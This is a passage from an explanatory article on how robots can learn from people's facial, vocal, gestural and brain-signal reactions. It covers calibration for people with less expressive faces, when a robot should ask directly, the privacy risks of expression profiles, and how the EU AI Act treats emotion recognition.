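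The article also warns against normalizing separately for each decision, which can lead a group to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A robot would come close to this mistake if it recalculated the spread of each person's reactions every evening. If it only folded towels one evening, the spread would be small, and a slight frown about a towel could count as much as a furious reaction to vacuuming the night before. It is safer to calculate the spread from a longer record that covers many kinds of event.

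A completely indifferent party has zero variance, so normalizing its values would mean dividing by zero. The article leaves those values unchanged, which is harmless because they favor no option. The problem is worse for robots because an indifferent person's face still moves when they chew or talk. The spread of their expressions is never zero, so a robot that follows the formula will count those movements as votes.

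Even with perfect measurements, somebody would have to decide whether people with weaker preferences should get an equal say. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their approach treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not." They cite the economist Lionel Robbins, who argued in 1938 that this assumption rests on ethics, not on scientific proof. The choice to have a robot divide by spread also rests on ethics. The designer may have good reasons to give everyone in a home equal influence, as elections do, but should not present the result as a measurement of how strongly each person feels.

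Calibration is mostly unnecessary when a robot learns from a single owner, because multiplying all of one person's evaluations by the same positive number doesn't change which action they rate highest. The scale does matter if the robot adds the owner's reactions to another reward, such as points for finishing quickly, or responds only to reactions above a fixed threshold.

### What equal payments can settle

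Anchor events help to distinguish people whose faces show little from people who are indifferent. If someone's face responds clearly to winning or losing $5 but not to the vacuum cleaner, they probably don't mind the vacuuming much. A robot could not infer this from watching only the vacuuming.

If the face doesn't respond to the $5 either, it is again unclear whether the person has a low gain or $5 means little to them. The same payment isn't necessarily worth the same to everyone, and assuming it is introduces its own bias.

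Suppose two people both have a gain of 1. One likes the vacuuming (+1) and the other dislikes it (−1). Five dollars is worth 1 to the first person but only 0.5 to the second, who is richer. A robot that assumes the payment is worth 1 to both will estimate the second person's gain at 0.5. It will then divide their reaction to the vacuuming by 0.5, read it as −2, and stop vacuuming. Measuring feelings in dollars this way gives more weight to the richer person.

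Ratings have a similar weakness, since one person's 8 out of 10 may be another's 6. Using several kinds of anchor narrows the possibilities. If someone's face hardly changes in response to money, a favorite song or a ruined dinner, yet they describe strong feelings about all three, they are more likely to be inexpressive than to feel little. But no set of anchors can rule out that one person feels everything less strongly than another.

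Anchors are more dependable for comparisons within one person. If $5 is worth the same to someone on Monday as on Friday, the robot can learn whether they mind a late breakfast more than a misplaced book without knowing how their feelings compare with anyone else's. The robot can also learn the sign of the gain from anchors, which it cannot do by dividing by spread.

### Drift and recalibration

A calibration can go out of date because the person changes. Medication wears off during the day, Parkinson's disease progresses over years, and people may react less to a robot once they are used to it. The readings can also change if someone moves the camera or adds a lamp.

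If the robot keeps updating its estimates, it may learn to ignore a lasting complaint. For example, if it starts vacuuming during dinner and its owner frowns through most meals, a median that covers only recent mealtimes will move toward the frown. The frown will then register more weakly, although the owner is as annoyed as before. Similarly, if the owner's reactions become stronger, the recent spread will grow, and dividing by it will shrink them again. The robot should therefore keep its original calibration for comparison and update the baseline only when it is idle.

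Anchor events avoid this problem because their value does not depend on how the robot interprets the face. But using only the most recent anchors gives a noisy estimate, and older ones may no longer apply. In the earlier example, the standard error was 0.11 with the latest twenty anchors and would be 0.25 with the latest four.

Slow changes are especially hard to detect. If someone's gain falls from 0.5 to 0.25, their reactions have half as much influence on the robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall at the usual 5% significance level, the robot would need about 63 anchor events before the change and 63 after it. At one a day, each set would take about two months to collect. If an owner's condition is likely to progress, the designer should schedule regular recalibration without waiting for the readings to show a change.

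Changes that follow a daily pattern need a different solution. A robot could store one gain for the hours when medication is working and another for when it has worn off, but it would need anchor events from both periods. If it asks for feedback only in the afternoon, it will have no data on how its owner's face responds before the morning dose.

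## Using other signals when the face carries little information

Calibration can't help when a person's face doesn't respond to events that matter to them. The robot then needs another source of feedback, such as the person's voice, a button or a direct question. Each of these requires some effort from the person and works badly for some people.

### How to tell that calibration has failed

The clearest sign that a face carries little information is that anchor events leave the readings unchanged. Suppose a robot records ten successes worth +1 and ten failures worth −1, with noise of 0.5, and the readings average 0.01 and −0.01. The estimated gain is 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.21 to 0.23. Even if the gain were 0.23, the top of that interval, the robot would need about 19 reactions from this person to learn as much as from one typical reaction. A designer could decide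 in advance that the robot stops relying on a face once the top of the interval falls below 0.25.

The estimate alone is unreliable, since it can be near zero because the robot has little data. With only two events of each kind, the same readings would be compatible with a gain of 0.5.

Before deciding that a face carries too little information to use, the designer should check that the tracker hasn't lost the face, that the learner is using the right facial movements, and that the anchors mattered to the person. If the person has Parkinson's disease, the robot should also repeat the test while their medication is working.

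### Adding a second signal

The robot doesn't have to ignore a weak face altogether. A Bayesian learner can combine several signals, each with its own gain g and noise σ. If their errors are independent, the variance V of the error that remains after one event satisfies

1/V = 1/τ² + g₁²/σ₁² + g₂²/σ₂² + …

where τ is the spread of evaluations that the learner expects. The table uses τ = 2 and the typical and low-gain teachers from the earlier examples. It assumes that the typical teacher's voice is as informative as their face.

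| Signals | V, typical teacher | V, low-gain teacher | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 0.80 | 3.20 | 4.0 |
| Face and voice, if the low-gain teacher's voice is as flat as their face | 0.44 | 2.67 | 6.0 |
| Face and voice, if the low-gain teacher's voice is typical | 0.44 | 0.76 | 1.7 |

Adding the voice helps the robot read both expressive and less expressive people more accurately, but it widens the gap in accuracy between them if the same condition flattens the face and the voice. Someone with facial paralysis may compensate with a livelier voice, and the robot would then read them almost as accurately as it reads an expressive person. Designers should therefore look for a second signal that still carries information in people whose faces show little.

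### What the alternatives cost, and whom they leave out

| Signal | Cost to the person | Who may lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Putting a reaction into words | People with alexithymia, people who speak little, speakers of languages the software handles badly |
| Tone of voice | None while they are talking anyway | People who watch in silence, people with speech disorders |
| Gestures and head movements | Little | People with Parkinson's disease, tremor or limited movement |
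| Corrections by hand | Reaching the robot and moving it or its work | People with weak or unsteady hands, anyone in another room |
| Button presses | Attention, and a free hand | People who are busy, tired or reluctant to complain |
| Brain signals | Wearing electrodes | People whose signals software decodes badly, anyone who won't wear a cap |

Gestures are a weak substitute for the face in Parkinson's disease, because the condition can limit expression in every nonverbal channel (Pettinati and Arkin, 2018, *A Robot to Provide Support in Stigmatizing Patient-Caregiver Relationships*). A correction by hand is often more informative than any expression, because it shows the robot what the person wanted instead. For example, moving a cup from the top shelf to the bottom one shows where the person wants it, which a frown would not.

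Button presses are easy to interpret but hard for people to keep up. Candon notes that explicit feedback takes mental effort, interrupts the interaction and draws people away from their own part of the task. In one of Candon's studies, however, people gave feedback sooner and more often when the robot reminded them before it changed its behavior.

A score from the task can't replace the person's feedback. Candon also describes a video game in which players all had the same clear goal but disagreed about whether an agent's assistance was helpful. Their opinions depended more on things like how annoying they found the agent than on how many points it won for them.

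### Inferring feelings from what patients say

Several groups have built or planned speech-based systems for people with Parkinson's disease. Valenti, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2019) wanted a device that would follow a conversation and warn a caregiver who was misled by a patient's still face. In *Using topic modeling to infer the emotional state of people*, they used interviews in which 117 patients talked about something enjoyable or frustrating from the past week. The program had to tell from the transcript which kind of experience a patient was describing.

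The researchers compared two methods. One found topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and learned which mixtures of topics went with each kind of experience. The other counted emotional words using a hand-sorted dictionary of about 6,400 entries. The table shows the share of transcripts each method classified correctly.

| Transcripts | Topics | Dictionary |
|---|---|---|
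| First 20 seconds, 13 words on average | 86% | 29% |
| Whole answer, 303 words on average | 56% | 74% |

These results are hard to interpret. Guessing should give about 50%, so the dictionary's 29% suggests that the test contained few transcripts. The researchers interviewed people up to four times and held back a tenth of the transcripts for testing, so the same person may have appeared in both sets. The program may also have learned which subjects patients enjoy talking about. Interpreting a remark such as "oh, never mind" after a robot spills tea is a different problem.

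Language models have made it much easier to use a person's words as a signal. In *Detecting neuropsychiatric fluctuations in Parkinson's Disease using patients' own words* (2025), Gemma-2, a small open model, analyzed what 33 patients said on and off their medication. It identified their medication state with 98% accuracy, and its estimates of their neuropsychiatric state correlated at 0.81 with their actual scores. A robot could use a similar model to decide which of two stored gains to apply at breakfast. But the experiment didn't test whether a model can infer what a patient thinks of a particular event.

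A robot should generally rely more on these patients' words than on their tone, because the disease also affects the voice. Patients may speak softly, vary their pitch less, pause more or slur words together. Software could mistake a flat voice for a sign of boredom, just as it mistakes a still face for a sign of sadness, and speech recognition may also get the words wrong. The patients in the 2019 study were in the early to middle stages, had taken their medication and could communicate without help, so the study provides little evidence about people with severe speech problems.

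### Robots that express a patient's feelings

In *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators*, Arkin proposed a robot that would supply the emotional cues missing from a patient's face. A small humanoid would sit in on conversations between patient and caregiver and use its posture, gestures and distance to show what the patient was feeling. It would infer those feelings from measurements such as heart rate and skin conductance, from the patient's words where possible, and from a hand-operated paddle. The paddle is a sensible addition because it lets patients correct the robot's inferences, although they need steady enough hands to use it.

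Pettinati and Arkin later developed a program to decide when such a robot should step in. It uses sensor readings to detect signs such as a raised voice or an averted gaze, checks them against a list of relationship problems, and responds to the most important problem it finds. If the caregiver seems inattentive or aggressive, for example, the robot tries to encourage empathy.

The model's list of problems includes a patient who says little, which the program takes as a sign of withdrawal, and a patient who shows no expression. Parkinson's disease can cause both in someone who is content, so the robot could repeat the error it is supposed to correct. Pettinati and Arkin were still setting up a study to validate the model when they published it, so it is evidence of a possible design but not of a benefit to patients.

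A robot that speaks for someone can also misrepresent them more than one that only learns from them. A robot vacuum cleaner that wrongly infers annoyance stops cleaning, while a robot mediating between a patient and a caregiver that makes the same mistake tells the caregiver that the patient is annoyed.

### Brain signals

Brain signals require no movement. When someone sees a robot make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can record an error-related potential, a characteristic, involuntary change in voltage. This recording technique is called electroencephalography (EEG).

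The experiment in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past several obstacles. It used existing EEG recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot make errors. A network estimated the probability p that a two-second recording contained an error response, and the learner received a reward of 1 − p in addition to the ordinary rewards for finishing the task and avoiding collisions.

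Late in training, the arm that learned from people's error responses succeeded in 39% of its attempts. An arm that learned only from success and collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed handwritten reward succeeded in 54%. The network recognized most people's error responses with 70% to 90% accuracy, but for some it did little better than guessing. The feedback improved learning even for people with weaker signals. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) also reports improved learning for nearly all of its 12 participants.

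None of these people watched the simulated arm, however, so the experiment can't show whether a learner could discover what one person prefers.

Differences in how accurately people's signals can be decoded would matter more in a shared home. If a decoder is equally accurate for errors and correct actions, about 40 readings at 55% accuracy provide, on average, as much evidence as one reading at 80%. Replacing the camera with electrodes could therefore help someone with a still face but leave someone else in the household with almost no influence on what the robot learns.

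### Asking people to exaggerate

A designer could also ask people to make their expressions clearer. The museum experiment by Li and colleagues suggests that this makes faces easier for a network to read, but the simulated agent still learned much less from facial expressions than from keypresses.

The main advantage of learning from spontaneous reactions is that they take no effort, and telling people to be expressive gives that up. Once people have to signal on purpose, a button or an agreed word is usually more accurate than an acted smile. Candon found that players' nonverbal behavior helped to predict their preferences in a game even though they weren't told to be expressive, so designers should first find out how much they can learn from spontaneous reactions.

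Having users exaggerate their expressions is hardest on the people whose reactions the learner already underweights. Some people with facial paralysis can't do it, and many people with Parkinson's disease can do it only by concentrating. For an autistic person, it may mean performing conventional expressions at home, much like masking. Other people may not want to exaggerate their expressions for a robot vacuum.

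People who agree to follow the instruction may also stop after a while. Suppose someone's gain rises from 0.25 to 0.75 while they follow it, and the robot calibrates to them that week. When they return to their usual expressions, the robot will estimate a failure worth −2 at about −0.7, and may treat the change as an improvement in its work.

It is fairer to let people choose a signal that suits them, such as a nod, a raised hand or a spoken "no". Exaggerated expressions can be one option, since they are useful to someone whose hands are full. People who choose not to use them should not lose influence over what the robot learns.

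### When to ask directly

If a person doesn't react with their face or voice, the robot should treat the lack of reaction as missing evidence unless the person's past behavior shows otherwise. How much the robot can infer depends on how often that person doesn't react to failures, compared with neutral events. Suppose two people never react to neutral events. If one of them reacts to 90% of failures, a lack of reaction from that person divides the odds of a failure by 10. If the other never reacts to failures either, a lack of reaction leaves the odds unchanged. The same reasoning applies when a person doesn't press a feedback button.

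A robot that treats an unresponsive face as a sign of indifference can become confident in a wrong estimate. Suppose it vacuums during dinner on sixteen evenings and the owner's face never moves. If its learner assumes a gain of 1, it will estimate the owner's evaluation at 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so the robot won't ask the owner. If the learner instead assumes a gain of 0 because this face doesn't respond, the standard deviation stays at its initial value of 2.

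The robot can use that remaining uncertainty to decide when to ask. If vacuuming is worth r to the person and not vacuuming is worth 0, the robot should vacuum only when r is positive. When its estimate of r is 0 with a standard deviation of s, a truthful answer improves the result by about 0.4 × s per evening on average. The table applies this to three people after sixteen evenings.

| Person | Standard deviation (s) | Benefit per evening | Benefit over ten evenings |
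|---|---|---|---|
| Typical teacher | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low-gain teacher | 0.89 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Person whose face never responds | 2.00 | 0.80 | 8.0 |

If a question is as unpleasant as one failure, it carries a penalty of 2. The robot should then ask the low-gain teacher and the person whose face never responds, but not the typical teacher. Even if the robot has learned from other people that vacuuming is usually worth +1, asking the person whose face never responds would still add a benefit of about 4 over ten evenings.

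Candon leaves to future work the question of how a robot should use implicit feedback to decide when to ask. One of Candon's proposals is to ask when a reaction differs from what the robot predicted. That rule would almost never apply to someone with a still face, because the robot would predict no reaction and see none. A robot should therefore also ask when it remains uncertain about someone after many opportunities to learn.

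Under this rule, people with still faces have to answer more questions. Designers can reduce this burden by having the robot ask about lasting preferences ("Should I vacuum during dinner?") instead of each event, and by limiting the number of questions per day. The robot should let people answer in whatever way they find easiest. It should also ask everyone a few questions, since an expressive person may be smiling out of politeness.

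### What an expression profile can reveal

The measurements that help a robot understand someone's face may also reveal information about their health. Ali, Myers and colleagues (2020), in *Facial expressions can detect Parkinson's disease*, used the variance of nine action units to identify people with the disease, with 95.6% accuracy on posed expressions. A robot that divides each reading by how much that person's expression usually varies stores much the same information. A record of someone's gain falling over several years could reveal even more, and might show a change before the person has seen a doctor.

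False alarms could do harm as well. Parkinson's disease affects about 6 in every 1,000 people in their sixties. If a program correctly classified 95% of people with the disease and 95% of people without it, then for every 1,000 people screened in that age group, it would flag about 6 who had the disease and 50 who did not. An insurer that obtained such profiles and acted on them would be wrong about roughly nine in ten of the people flagged.

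Consent to a robot that "learns your preferences" doesn't clearly cover any of this. Designers should explain that the profile may reveal a medical condition, keep it on the robot if possible, and let people inspect and delete it. Visitors and other members of the household need a choice too. If someone refuses, the robot should offer them a button or ask them questions, so that they can influence it without giving up their privacy.

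### Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's original prohibitions have applied since February 2, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* interpret the ban broadly. They treat concluding that someone is happy as emotion recognition, but not merely detecting a smile. Satisfaction and amusement count as emotions, so a robot that converts a smile into approval probably falls under these rules even if its designers call the result a reward. Switching to another signal may not help, because the guidelines also cover inferences from voice, gestures, typing rhythm and EEG,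 though not from written text. A button press with an agreed meaning should also fall outside the rules, since the robot doesn't infer an emotion from the person's body.

The workplace includes factories, warehouses, shops and museums, and the ban protects trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. So a warehouse robot that learned from workers' frowns would probably be illegal. A museum robot could learn from visitors without breaking this rule, but it would have to avoid tracking the guards. Schools and universities can't require students to use an emotion-reading app, although people may use the same app on their own.

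If a robot like the one Pettinati and Arkin designed watched a paid caregiver in a private home for signs of aggression, it would be inferring a worker's emotions in the workplace. The medical exception its makers might invoke is narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, therapeutic uses should qualify only if the system is a certified medical device, and general monitoring of well-being does not. The safety exception covers life and health but not property, so a company couldn't use it to protect its stock from damage by robots.

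Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk. A July 2026 amendment postponed the obligations for such systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them afterwards, but systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline in 2030. The amendment did not postpone the duty of organizations to disclose that they use emotion recognition. The law firm VdA confirms that this duty has applied since August 2, 2026.

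The same amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), makes it easier to test a learner for unequal treatment. Such a test may require recording who has Parkinson's disease or autism, and EU law restricts the use of health data. The amendment lets the makers and users of AI systems in general process sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, only the makers of high-risk systems had this permission. According to Orrick, testers must first consider whether synthetic or less sensitive data would be enough. If not, they must replace names with codes, restrict who can see the data and delete it promptly.
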